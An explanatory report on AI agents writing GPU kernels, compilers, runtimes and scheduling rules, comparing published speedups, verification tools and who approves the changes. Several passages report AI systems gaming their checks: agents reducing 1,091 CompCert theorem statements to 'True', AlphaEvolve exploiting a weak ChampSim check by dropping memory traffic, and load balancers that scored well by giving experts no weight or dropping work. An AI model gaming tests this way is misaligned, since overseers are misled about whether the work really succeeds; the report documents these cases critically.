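Each time the engine calls an operation, `apply()` looks up the input sizes in the index and runs the chosen kernel, with the original kernel as a fallback. Engineers can turn the tool on with a single setting, and turning it off returns every call to the original kernel.

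The index also limits the harm from kernels that are fast only at the tested sizes, because it matches each kernel to sizes at which it has been measured. But it has no step for a person to approve each kernel, so whoever sets the error limit in effect approves every kernel that stays below it.

Xing and colleagues tested the tool on one small operation in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model running in SGLang. Looking up the kernel took 1 to 2 microseconds per call and added less than 0.8% to the time for a whole request. They then swapped in two AI-written kernels. With 64 requests in a batch, the results were:

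| Kernel | Time for the kernel | Time for a whole request |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

The team describes the Gemini kernel as faster than the original, but at this batch size both AI-written kernels were slower. The test shows that the switch works but not that it saved time. The team also concludes that a kernel's efficiency carries over directly to the whole system, but the figures fit this only loosely. The GPT-5 kernel added 0.0135 ms per call and 121 ms per request. At the same rate, the Gemini kernel should have added 43 ms per request, but it added only 5 ms. Each figure is an average of only four requests, which may explain part of the gap.

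These kernels came from 2025 models, and newer models do better. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (May 2026) reported that the SyFI team won three prizes, including a first place, in a FlashInfer contest with 245 submissions. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote every line of the team's kernels.

Switching back to the original kernel helps only once someone has noticed a problem. Companies can limit the damage before then by releasing changes gradually. Together AI's *The production platform for open-weight AI inference* (2026) describes several ways to do this for whole model deployments. A canary release sends a small share of real requests to the new version first, and a shadow test sends it copies of real requests without using its replies. The platform can also return to the old version automatically if a measurement crosses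 a limit set by the customer. This would catch a kernel that crashes or slows the service down, but one that makes the model's answers slightly worse could stay within the limits.

### Validation at Databricks

In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin describe Proteus, a system at the data company Databricks that writes kernels for the exact input sizes a model uses. Like Amazon's team, they found that checking kernels was a bigger bottleneck than writing them.

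Some early candidates looked fast only because the comparison was unfair. One could reuse compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another bundled many kernel launches into one, while the baseline still launched each kernel separately. Proteus now clears leftover code and times the candidate and the baseline the same way, with more than one timer if a result needs a cross-check. It keeps some tests hidden, flags speedups that the hardware could not deliver, and times each winner again before building on it.

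The team also had to cut back its store of lessons from earlier runs. On one long run, the system spent most of its tokens finding and passing along old notes, which did not improve the next kernel. The prompt now includes only short notes that describe a situation and what to do about it.

Databricks reports that its kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B, an open language model, ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones available in vLLM. The one kernel that the team describes in detail gained less, with a speedup of at most 1.6 times at any input size. Its fastest version took 0.018 ms, compared with 0.025 ms for the baseline. That version suits batches of four requests with particular data sizes, so a production kernel would have to combine several specialized versions. The team does not report how much faster the whole model became, or whether it uses any of the kernels to serve customers.

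### Who approves the changes

In November 2026, Together AI introduced Together Compiler, which uses AI agents to rewrite and merge the kernels in a model's forward pass. The company's *Polymorphic Inference* presents it as a way to keep a service tuned as models, traffic and chips change. Together AI had previously written "megakernels" by hand, each combining many operations into one large kernel. According to its *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, the agents' code produced 2,118 tokens a second with the small model Llama 3.2 1B on a B200, 28% more than the 1,649 produced by the hand-written megakernels.

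In *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, Cross (2026) reports a much larger claim for AMD's MI355X chip, up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU, but does not name the baseline. Cross also reports that an engineer must approve every change the agents make before it goes into production, even if it does well in tests. Together AI has not published details of how the engineers review the code.

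Another provider, Baseten, reports in *Agentic kernels in production* that AI-written kernels cut response time by 42.3% for the image generator Qwen-Image (1.73 times as fast) and by 15.2% for another image generator, FLUX.2 (1.18 times as fast). Baseten also reports that the language model MiniMax M3 produced only 5.5% more tokens per second, in line with the small gains for language models in the FastKernels test.

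The companies' accounts say more about the gains than about who decided to use the new code:

| Company | Who set the goal | Who approved the change | What the account leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Engineers, who wrote the scoring program | Not stated in the announcement | The kernel's share of training time |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's team, based on measurements of the live service | Not stated | The baseline and the kernels' share of the cost |
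| Meta | An engineer, who names the operation, the chip and the target speed | Not stated | The baseline for MTIA |
| Databricks | Databricks' team | An automated system decides what may ship | The gain for the whole model |
| Together AI | Not stated | An engineer, for every change | How the review works |

Kernels written by Amazon's agents are typically about 7,000 lines long. If Together AI's kernels are anywhere near that long, the engineers who approve them may rely more on test results than on reading the code, so they are mostly judging whether the tests were good enough.

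## Compilers: tuned, replaced and written by AI

A better compiler can speed up every program it compiles, while a faster kernel speeds up one operation. AI systems now write some of the decision rules inside existing compilers, translate kernels in place of a compiler, and build whole compilers from scratch. Checking their output becomes more important as they take over more of the translation.

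### How a compiler decides

A compiler first works out the structure of the source code and turns it into an intermediate representation (IR), a form that is easier to analyze. A series of passes then rewrites the IR to make the program faster or smaller. Finally, the compiler chooses instructions for the chip and assigns values to registers. LLVM, an open-source compiler framework, supplies passes and code generation for many languages, and Triton's compiler uses it.

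One pass decides whether to inline each function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. Take this C program:

```
static int square(int x) { return x * x; }
int room(void) { return square(5) + 1; }
```

Inlining turns the second function's body into `return 5 * 5 + 1;`. A later pass can do the arithmetic in advance, leaving `return 26;`. Nothing calls `square` any more, so the compiler deletes it, and the program is smaller and faster. But inlining a 200-line function in 50 places would add thousands of lines. The program would be larger and might run more slowly because its instructions no longer fit in the chip's cache.

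For each call, the compiler first checks whether inlining is legal, for instance whether it has the function's code, and then estimates whether inlining is worthwhile. A program with 30 calls allows more than a billion (2³⁰) combinations of decisions, and inlining one call can change the benefit of inlining another. Compilers therefore use heuristics, or rules of thumb. A bad heuristic makes the program slower or larger, but the results are still correct because inlining the call and leaving it alone are both legal.

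### AI-written rules in LLVM

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced LLVM's hand-written rule for inlining with a trained model when compiling for small program size. The resulting programs were up to 7% smaller than those from LLVM's existing size optimization. The same model still worked well after developers had spent months changing those programs. However, each new use of this approach requires engineers to build a neural network into the compiler.

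Google's Magellan system uses AlphaEvolve to write the rule as ordinary C++ code instead. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Magellan*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. A Gemini model proposes a rule but leaves its numerical settings open, such as how much weight to give a constant argument like the 5 in `square(5)`.
2. Magellan rebuilds LLVM with the new rule, compiles a large real program and measures the result.
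3. An autotuner tries different numbers for the settings, without calling the model again.
4. AlphaEvolve uses the scores to choose which rules to alter next.

The search began with a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half without the autotuner, the best rule made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rule did. With the autotuner, Magellan passed a 5% reduction in about five hours, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%.

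The winning rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for the hand-written one. It readily inlines any function with a single caller, like `square`, because the compiler can then delete the original. Chen and colleagues caution that a rule that had to balance size and speed, as LLVM's does, might not be so short.

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had provided insights for compiler strategies that cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. The figure probably comes from Magellan, whose rule shrank more than ten production programs by an average of 8.79%. The neural network already in use shrank the same programs by 8.52%, so replacing it with the new rule would make them only about 0.3% smaller. The main benefit is that the rule is short, and engineers can read and maintain it like the rest of the compiler.

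Speed was harder to improve. Testing each candidate meant compiling and running a large program, and the timings were noisy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule, the test program ran 2.4% slower than with LLVM's rule. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat LLVM when it started from scratch, but it reached a gain of 0.61% when it started from the older model's best rule. The team also tried Magellan on XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning models, where its rule for choosing among equivalent versions of a computation did 7% better than hand-written rules.

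Magellan's inlining rules cannot make a program wrong, provided the rest of LLVM works as intended. LLVM checks that inlining a call is legal before running the rule, which can only return yes or no. If a rule returned no for every call, `room` would still return 26 but take slightly longer.

### Translating kernels without the compiler

An AI that writes the chip's instructions itself has no such protection. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on Triton kernels. Triton normally translates a kernel through several IRs into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. The team had GPT-6 Astra write the PTX directly from the Triton source. NVIDIA's assembler still turned the PTX into machine code.

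The model received each kernel with its input sizes, number of threads and target chip already fixed. After each attempt, a test program assembled the PTX, checked for memory errors, compared its outputs with the Triton version's and measured its speed. The agent then used a profiler to find the bottleneck, and several subagents tried to remove it.

The team tested twelve common kernels on three generations of NVIDIA chips (L40S, H100 and B200) and ten kernels from recent research papers on the B200. These are some of the results, relative to Triton's own compiler after autotuning:

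| Kernel | Chip | Speed relative to Triton |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | H100 | 0.83 |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | H100 | 1.61 |
| FlashAttention | B200 | 1.37 |
| Convolution, 8-bit | B200 | 2.23 |
| BitDelta | B200 | 3.34 |

Simple operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero ran within about 1% of Triton's speed. The large gains came from changes that Triton's compiler does not make. BitDelta, for example, stores some of a model's weights as single bits that stand for −1 or +1. Triton's code unpacks each bit, calculates the weight, converts it to a 16-bit number and passes it through shared memory. The AI's code inserts the stored bit as the sign bit of the number 1 and writes the result directly to the memory that feeds the tensor cores.

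The table shows the best results, but a single run can do worse. Five runs on FlashAttention produced kernels 1.08 to 1.37 times as fast as Triton's, with an average of 1.24. A search typically costs less than $1.50 for a simple kernel and $5 to $12 for a convolution or matrix multiplication, whereas Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds. Each search also covers only one set of input sizes on one chip. That cost makes sense for a kernel that runs constantly on thousands of chips, but not for code that a researcher changes every few minutes.

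This approach has only recently become competitive. On 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97, and GPT-6 Astra matched Triton. Astra also seemed to follow the code it was given instead of recalling familiar kernels. In one test, the team changed a plus to a minus in a matrix multiplication. In another, they gave a kernel a name and comments that described two different functions, and neither the name nor the comments were reliable. Astra translated what the code actually did in both cases.

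### Checking AI-written instructions

AI-written PTX can read the wrong memory address or contain race conditions, and a kernel with these bugs can pass many random tests and fail later. Ordinary compilers have bugs too, but fixing a bug in a compiler pass removes it from every program compiled afterwards. Each AI translation is new code, so fixing a mistake in one does not prevent similar mistakes in the next.

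Costa and colleagues therefore added Volta, a program that tries to prove two kernels equivalent. It runs every thread with symbols in place of numbers, checks for conflicts between threads, and compares the resulting formulas using exact arithmetic. When the agent had to satisfy the original version of Volta as well as the ordinary tests, its kernels became much slower:

| 16-bit kernel on the B200 | Speed with tests only | Speed with tests and proof |
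|---|---|---|
| Matrix-vector multiplication | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| FlashAttention | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Convolution | 1.35 | 0.77 |

Volta did not cover the newest chips' instructions, so the agent had to avoid many of the features that make these chips fast. After the team extended Volta, it could verify ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. BitDelta, which had the largest speedup in the study, was not among them and was checked only by tests.

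The extensions also increased Volta's trusted code from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and an error in that code could lead Volta to accept a faulty kernel. Costa and colleagues do not claim that their additions are sound. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK are working on the same problem with a tool called TensorLean. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that the tool proved 83 of 149 PTX kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs.

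### A C compiler written by 16 agents

AI agents can also write the compiler itself. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in the language Rust. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and large programs such as the databases SQLite and Postgres. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini used.

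Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. Compiling Linux was a single task, however, so all 16 agents kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, a long-established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault involved the selected files, and the agents could narrow it down further. This let different agents work on different bugs.

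The compiler still had serious gaps:

- It called GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version was too large.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's.
- With all its optimizations on, it produced slower programs than GCC did with all optimizations off.
- By the end, new features and repairs often broke something that had worked before.

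Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation". That description fits the compiler's failures, since the agents reproduced a well-understood design but not the decades of optimization work in GCC. They also had GCC to compare against, while a team writing the first compiler for a new chip has no such reference for the chip-specific parts.

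In its Novel Compiler test, Anthropic equates a 90% pass rate on complex tests with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview passed 77.2%, compared with 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 65.8% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did pass the 40-hour mark on two other tasks in the same set, kernel optimization and forecasting. Its kernels reached a 399-fold speedup, above the required 300-fold. Compiler writing was therefore still harder for it than the other two tasks, although Anthropic has since released stronger models.

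### A compiler that comes with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program should. Its first version took about three person-years. Its proofs use the proof assistant Rocq. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that one expert, directing many AI agents, moved CompCert's core to another proof assistant, Lean, in about six weeks. The agents had to complete 4,908 proofs. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with them gave technical direction.

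The theorem statements still needed review, because Lean can check that a proof establishes its statement but not that the statement is the right one. Agents first translated the definitions and theorems, leaving most proofs for later. Although the code built without errors, the first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove and guarantees nothing about the compiler.

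GPT-6 Astra then spent 24 hours improving the Lean version. Its changes included inlining more code and copying the bodies of some loops, and it had to keep the whole proof valid throughout. On 29 small test programs, the new compiler's output took 11.7% less time to run than the original CompCert's. Given the same amount of time with the Rocq version, the same model cut running time by 2.3%. Some of the difference may come from differences between the two starting compilers, and there was only one attempt with each.

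With a proof of the whole translation, an AI can safely change the transformations themselves, whereas in Magellan it could choose only between options that LLVM had already found legal. However, CompCert compiles C for ordinary processors, and its proof does not cover reading the source text, printing the assembly code or linking. A GPU compiler would also need a proof that handles thousands of threads sharing memory.

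### VibeTensor: a runtime without human code review

A deep-learning runtime, such as the one in PyTorch, manages a chip's memory, sends operations to the right kernels and calculates how to adjust a model's weights during training. In *VibeTensor*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA had AI agents write a new runtime in about two months. People set the requirements and priorities but did not review individual changes. The agents kept a change if it passed their builds, tests and comparisons with existing software such as PyTorch.

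The result has about 202,000 lines of code, including 54,000 lines of tests and a set of AI-written kernels. It trained three small models. On the forward pass, the attention kernel ran at 1.54 times the speed of PyTorch's in one training setup but only 0.67 times in a test with small batches.

Some faults appeared only when parts of the system ran together for a long time. In one case, a kernel port passed its first checks, but training went wrong after many steps because the system reused GPU memory without clearing it. The agents fixed the bug and added a test that runs many training steps in a row. Xu and colleagues also describe a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that work correctly on their own combine into a slow system. They present VibeTensor as a research project, not as a replacement for PyTorch.

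### Do agents make machine-learning compilers unnecessary?

If agents can write fast PTX and whole runtimes, engineers may not need compilers to optimize machine-learning models. But the developers of TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler, think a small shared compiler will remain useful. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, quotes a post they wrote that November. They argue that optimizing a kernel takes many attempts, each requiring time and money, and that without a shared foundation, agents would have to rebuild the same basic tools for every new kernel.

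TIRx is a kernel language that Apache TVM's *Overview* describes as a base for both expert-written and AI-written kernels. Unlike older compilers, it avoids automatic optimizations based on heuristics and leaves those decisions to whoever writes the kernel. Its tools check memory access and thread coordination, and its developers have defined its IR in Lean to make proofs easier. They suggest that in future "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", only the tools to understand and verify programs.

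Another argument for keeping compilers is that they need less computation than language models. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, points out that a purpose-built algorithm can assign data to a chip's memory in milliseconds, while a language model would need billions of operations for each of the thousands of tokens in its answer. Klaiber expects models to run compilers as tools, and to write more of the kernels and chip-specific code themselves. The costs that Costa and colleagues report support keeping compilers for routine compilation, but the speedups they report show that spending more can be worthwhile for heavily used kernels.

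Together AI argues the opposite, that agents should optimize each model's code directly. When it built Together Compiler, the company expected an IR to help its agents understand complicated serving software. Barber reports that agents working from the source code spent about 20% of their time reading it, but could make the software run faster than agents using the IR could. Even an expanded version of the IR from PyTorch's compiler could not express some of the optimizations they found. Agents also did worse with expert strategies than with the plain instruction that gave Barber's article its title.

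Sul and Ré (2026), at Stanford, describe a similar experience in *Retire the Abstractions*. They had built a layer of C++ tools to manage the complexity of megakernels, then found that with agents they could write a new megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model without that layer. They still had to supply the main ideas, and agents could not yet write a megakernel in one attempt. *VibeServe* (2026) applies the same approach to serving engines. Its agents can start from an empty repository and build an engine for one model, one type of hardware and one kind of workload.

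Sul and Ré also give a strong reason for caution. When ten teams use the same framework, they all test the same code and a fix for one helps the others, but if each team uses its own custom megakernel, each has a separate set of bugs.

One controlled test suggests that whether a compiler's intermediate representation (IR) helps an agent depends on the model. *The Canonical Parallel Form as a Substrate for Parallelizing Compilers* (2026) describes agents optimizing 40 kernels for ordinary processors, starting either from the original C code or from a compiler's IR written out as C. The IR raised GPT-OSS-120B's speedups by a factor of 1.25 but made no clear difference to the speedups from two other models. For one of those two, Kimi-K2.7-Code, it also made a typical kernel about 50% more expensive to optimize. The IR did not significantly change how many kernels any of the models solved.

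These results don't settle the dispute, because nobody has compared TIRx with direct optimization on the same models and budget. Both sides agree that programs need a trustworthy reference to check against. Sul and Ré kept their reference programs and error limits when they dropped their C++ layer. Edward Yang (2026), in *PyTorch*, proposes that plain PyTorch code could increasingly serve as the reference for separate, faster production code. The case for a shared compiler is therefore stronger for checking programs than for optimizing them.

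Some existing compilers are already changing to suit agents. OpenAI has used its coding agent Codex to remove automatic rules from Triton, according to Barber, who works at Meta. One rule merged a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, which rounds once instead of twice and so can slightly change a kernel's results. A small edit to the code could unexpectedly switch the merging on or off. OpenAI removed the rule and wrote the merged instruction explicitly into its own kernels that had relied on it, but did not do this for other companies' kernels. When an OpenAI engineer told a Triton conference that the change was already in the public version, some of the audience began searching their own code.

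## Cluster scheduling and load balancing

Load balancers spread work over machines or chips that are already running. Like cluster schedulers, many of them rely on short decision rules, which suit AlphaEvolve's kind of search. One rule found this way has been running across Google's data centers since at least 2024, but most of the other results come from simulators.

### Packing jobs onto machines

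A job needs several resources at once, mainly processor cores and memory, and a machine can take the job only if it has enough of each. Suppose two machines each have 64 cores and 256 GB of memory, and eight jobs are waiting:

- Four jobs need 8 cores and 64 GB each.
- Four jobs need 24 cores and 64 GB each.

Together the jobs need 128 cores and 512 GB of memory, exactly what the two machines have. All eight can run if each machine takes two of each kind. But if the scheduler puts the four 8-core jobs on one machine, they use all of its memory and only half of its cores. The other 32 cores are stranded, meaning they are free but no job can use them. The second machine has enough cores for only two of the 24-core jobs, so the other two have to wait.

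Fitting jobs onto machines with limited CPU, memory and other resources is a vector bin packing problem. Finding the best arrangement takes too long with thousands of machines, and a scheduler also has to place each job without information about which jobs will arrive next. Schedulers therefore use a heuristic that gives every suitable machine a score.

### The rule AlphaEvolve found for Borg

Google's scheduler, Borg, first works out which machines can run a job and then ranks them. Novikov and colleagues printed the scoring function that AlphaEvolve found:

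```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Here `required` is what the job needs and `free` is what the machine has available. Despite its name, each "residual" is the share of the machine's free capacity that the job would take. The table scores a job that needs 8 cores and 64 GB on two invented machines:

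| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 16 cores, 128 GB | 32 cores, 80 GB |
| CPU share | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Memory share | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Memory share / CPU share | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| CPU share / memory share | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Score | −3.00 | −4.56 |
| Free after the job | 8 cores, 64 GB | 24 cores, 16 GB |

Machine A has the higher score and would still have room for another job of the same kind. Machine B would be left with 24 cores but very little memory.

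The two ratios in the formula add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so a machine scores lower if its free resources are in different proportions from the job's needs. The other two terms lower the score of a machine that the job would nearly fill. A third machine with 64 cores and 512 GB free would score −2.25 and beat the other two. Among machines with the right proportions, the rule therefore picks the one with the most free resources instead of filling one machine before using the next.

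AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Borg was already using. Its evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers, built from historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. Engineers then tested the new rule on recent workloads the search had not seen, and rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. When Novikov and colleagues announced this in May 2025, the rule had been in production for more than a year.

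In a hypothetical fleet of a million identical machines, a 0.7% gain would equal the capacity of 7,000 machines. Google did not report how much capacity was stranded before the change, so the figure doesn't show how much is left to recover. Google also did not say how much of the gain went to AI work. The rule considers only processors and memory and is tailored to Google's own jobs and machines, so another company's cluster might need a different formula.

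Like Magellan's inlining rules in LLVM, the scoring function can only choose among options that other software has already found valid. A bad version could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that cannot run it.

### Code or a neural network

Researchers were using machine learning for scheduling before language models could write useful code. In 2019, Mao and colleagues presented Decima, a neural network trained with reinforcement learning to schedule data-processing jobs. In a system like this, the network makes the scheduling decisions itself, and engineers cannot easily tell from its weights why it made them.

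Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's code for Google's Borg scheduler performed better than deep reinforcement learning and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. If Borg assigns a job to an unexpected machine, an engineer can calculate the scores by hand, as in the table above.

Google does run a learned model inside Borg for a different purpose, predicting how long virtual machines will last. According to Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, engineers compiled the model into the scheduler itself to avoid a circular dependency, in which the scheduler would have relied on prediction servers that it also had to schedule. The compiled model typically makes a prediction in 9 microseconds, 780 times as fast as a comparable setup with separate servers. It also goes through the same tests and gradual rollout as any other change to the scheduler. Neural networks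 can therefore work in a production scheduler, but integrating one takes more engineering than adding a seven-line function.

A language model could also make each scheduling decision directly. *DynaSchedBench* (2026) compared ten models with 24 simple rules, such as giving the shortest task priority, by measuring how far each method's finishing time was from the best result. The models' average gaps ranged from 1.01% to 1.93%, while the best single rule had a gap of 1.11% and the worst had a gap of about 52%. The models therefore avoided very bad schedules but had no clear advantage over a good rule. They included small and older models such as GPT-5 Mini, and stronger ones might do better. Even then, a cluster that places many jobs a second would need a model call for each decision, while a rule written once by a model takes almost no compute to run.

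### Cache replacement policies

AlphaEvolve has also written replacement policies for processor caches, which keep recently used data close to the processor's cores. A replacement policy determines what to discard when the cache is full. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had helped find better policies in two days, a task that had previously taken people months.

Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, connected AlphaEvolve to ChampSim, a simulator that researchers use to compare processor designs, and had it write cache policies in C++. After two days, it had a policy that let a simulated multicore processor execute 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle on traces of Google's workloads than the best earlier policy did. On SPEC 2006, a benchmark that cache researchers have worked on for years, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. Such small margins are normal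 in this field, where the previous record holder had won by 1.2% to 1.6%.

The simulator's slow speed limited the search. A full test of one policy on a single-core processor could take more than 12 hours, and some multicore tests took two to four days. The team therefore searched with runs of 100 million instructions and checked promising policies on runs of a billion. Some gains from the short runs did not carry over to the long ones.

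*CHIA* (2026), which presents a framework for AI-driven hardware research, describes an early ArchAgent experiment in which AlphaEvolve exploited a badly enforced check in ChampSim. Its policy dropped some memory traffic, so it appeared faster. The team calls this a "simulator escape". People had written ChampSim for colleagues who would not try to cheat it. Gupta and colleagues checked the final policies by hand to make sure real hardware could implement them. The gains were measured in simulation, and Google's announcement does not mention a chip that uses the policies.

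### Ten problems at Berkeley

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, call their version of this method AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS). A person defines the problem and supplies a simulator, and an AI system writes and tests the algorithms. For the follow-up paper, the team tried OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten problems. Each framework ran three times with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 3 Pro, for up to 100 rounds per run. *Let the Barbarians In* lists these results:

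| Problem | Reported result against the existing method | Search time | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Repair score 11.8% better | 8 hours | $15 |
| Moving data between clouds | No improvement | 1 hour | $15 |
| Balancing experts across GPUs | Same balance, calculated 13 times as fast | 5 hours | $15 |
| Placing models on GPUs | 20.9% cheaper | 1 hour | $15 |
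| Reordering tables for a language model | Similar cache use, reordering 3.9 times as fast | 1 hour | $20 |
| Ordering database transactions known in advance | 60% better | Under 2 hours | $20 |
| Using spot machines in one region | 6% better on average | 5 hours | $30 |
| Using spot machines in several regions | 17% cheaper on average | 3 hours | $25 |
| Coordinating several AI agents | 7% better on a programming test | Under 2 hours | $15 |
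| Controlling network congestion | Queues 49% shorter, similar throughput | 1 hour | $15 |

The times and costs cover only the automated search. Researchers also spent a few hours to a few days per problem writing the prompt and evaluator.

The table shows the best outcomes, and repeated runs were less consistent. On the agent coordination problem, all six combinations of framework and model averaged below the human design. At least one combination beat the human design on eight of the ten problems, but a team could not have predicted which one. Each search costs $15 to $30, so a team can afford to try all six.

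### Balancing experts in a mixture-of-experts model

A serving engine spreads the sub-networks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model over several GPUs. Some experts process many more tokens than others. If the busiest ones share a GPU, the other GPUs finish early and wait for it.

A balancing algorithm decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. Suppose eight experts have loads of 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and each of four GPUs has room for two. A zigzag pattern deals them out from the first GPU to the fourth and then back again:

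| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Second pass, reversed | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the second pass also ran from the first GPU to the fourth, the GPUs' total loads would be 120, 100, 80 and 60. Berkeley measures balance as the average load divided by the highest load, which would be 90/120, or 0.75, compared with a perfect 1 for the zigzag.

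DeepSeek's open-source algorithm places one expert at a time, searching for the GPU with the least load. This is slow in Python. An unpublished algorithm from a leading AI company used the zigzag and handled many experts in one operation. The AI-written versions did the same and were faster still:

| Time to calculate a new placement | Cheng and colleagues | *Let the Barbarians In* |
|---|---|---|
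| DeepSeek's algorithm | 540 ms | 693 ms |
| Unpublished company algorithm | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms |
| AI-written algorithm | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms |
| Reported speedup over the company algorithm | 5 times | 13 times |

Cheng and colleagues spent less than $10 on their five-hour search, and the later search cost less than $15. Their summary table gives a twofold speedup, but the measured times support a fivefold one.

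Both speedups apply to the balancing algorithm, not the model being served. All the algorithms reached the same balance score of about 0.66, so the busiest GPU still had roughly 1.5 times the average load. The best AI-written version saves 18 ms each time the engine recalculates the placement. An engine that did this once a minute and paused each time would save 0.03% of its time. A faster algorithm could let the engine rebalance more often and keep up with sudden changes in demand, but the team did not measure whether users would get tokens sooner. A real engine also has to move the experts' weights between GPUs, which can take much longer than the calculation.

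One search for a load balancer produced a false solution that achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. The team stopped this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. In a post for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the team describes another load balancer that did well because it dropped some of its work.

### Cheaper cloud computing with spot machines

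Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% below the normal price, but can take them back at any time. A customer with a deadline has to decide when to use a spot machine, when to wait for one, and when to pay for an ordinary machine. Each switch also takes setup time.

The best published method, Uniform Progress, keeps a job on a steady schedule. If a job needs 40 hours of computing and has a deadline in 50 hours, it should have finished 20 hours of work after 25. When the job falls behind, the method takes any spot machine it can get and otherwise pays full price. This can waste time setting up machines that the cloud provider soon takes back. If setup takes 12 minutes and the provider takes the machine back after 15, the job gets only three minutes of work done.

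The AI-written policy records how long spot machines have recently stayed available:

1. With plenty of time left, it can wait for a more stable spot machine.
2. As the deadline gets closer, it moves to an ordinary machine and stays there until spot machines have been available for long enough.
3. With no time to spare, it always uses an ordinary machine.

*Let the Barbarians In* presents the saving on cloud costs as 35%, a figure from the single best trace (a record of when spot machines were available). The average improvement over Uniform Progress, the human-designed policy, was 6%. GEPA found the new policy in about five hours for less than $30. In the repeated runs, only GEPA beat Uniform Progress on average. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve produced more expensive policies than Uniform Progress with both language models.

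Savings were larger when the policy could also move a job between regions. The follow-up gives an average of 17%, compared with the 26% that Cheng and colleagues had reported, and ADRS (2025), a post by the same team, gives a maximum of 48%. No published method was available for comparison in the multi-region setting, so the team adapted Uniform Progress to several regions and compared its policy with that version.

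### Did the AI discover anything new?

One objection to the expert-balancing result is that the zigzag is an old idea. The company's algorithm already used it, and sports leagues use the same pattern when teams take turns picking players. Cheng and colleagues reply that the company's code was never public, so it is very unlikely to have been in the training data of the Gemini models they used. But the models could have learned the pattern from many other places. The AI-written version did improve on the company's code by using the zigzag in more stages and refining the order of the experts.

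OpenEvolve started from a random way of ordering database transactions and arrived at the best published method, which the team concedes was probably because the model had seen the paper. When the task was changed so that all transactions were known in advance, OpenEvolve found an algorithm that beat this method. The team knew of no earlier solution to that version of the problem.

People also supplied some of the ideas. In one expert-balancing search, progress stopped after 12 rounds. The researchers then added a hint about proportional allocation, and the model produced Hamilton's method, an 18th-century procedure for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. The source of an idea matters a great deal when judging whether AI can do original systems research, though it may not matter to a company that just wants a faster algorithm.

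### Wrong simulators and new workloads

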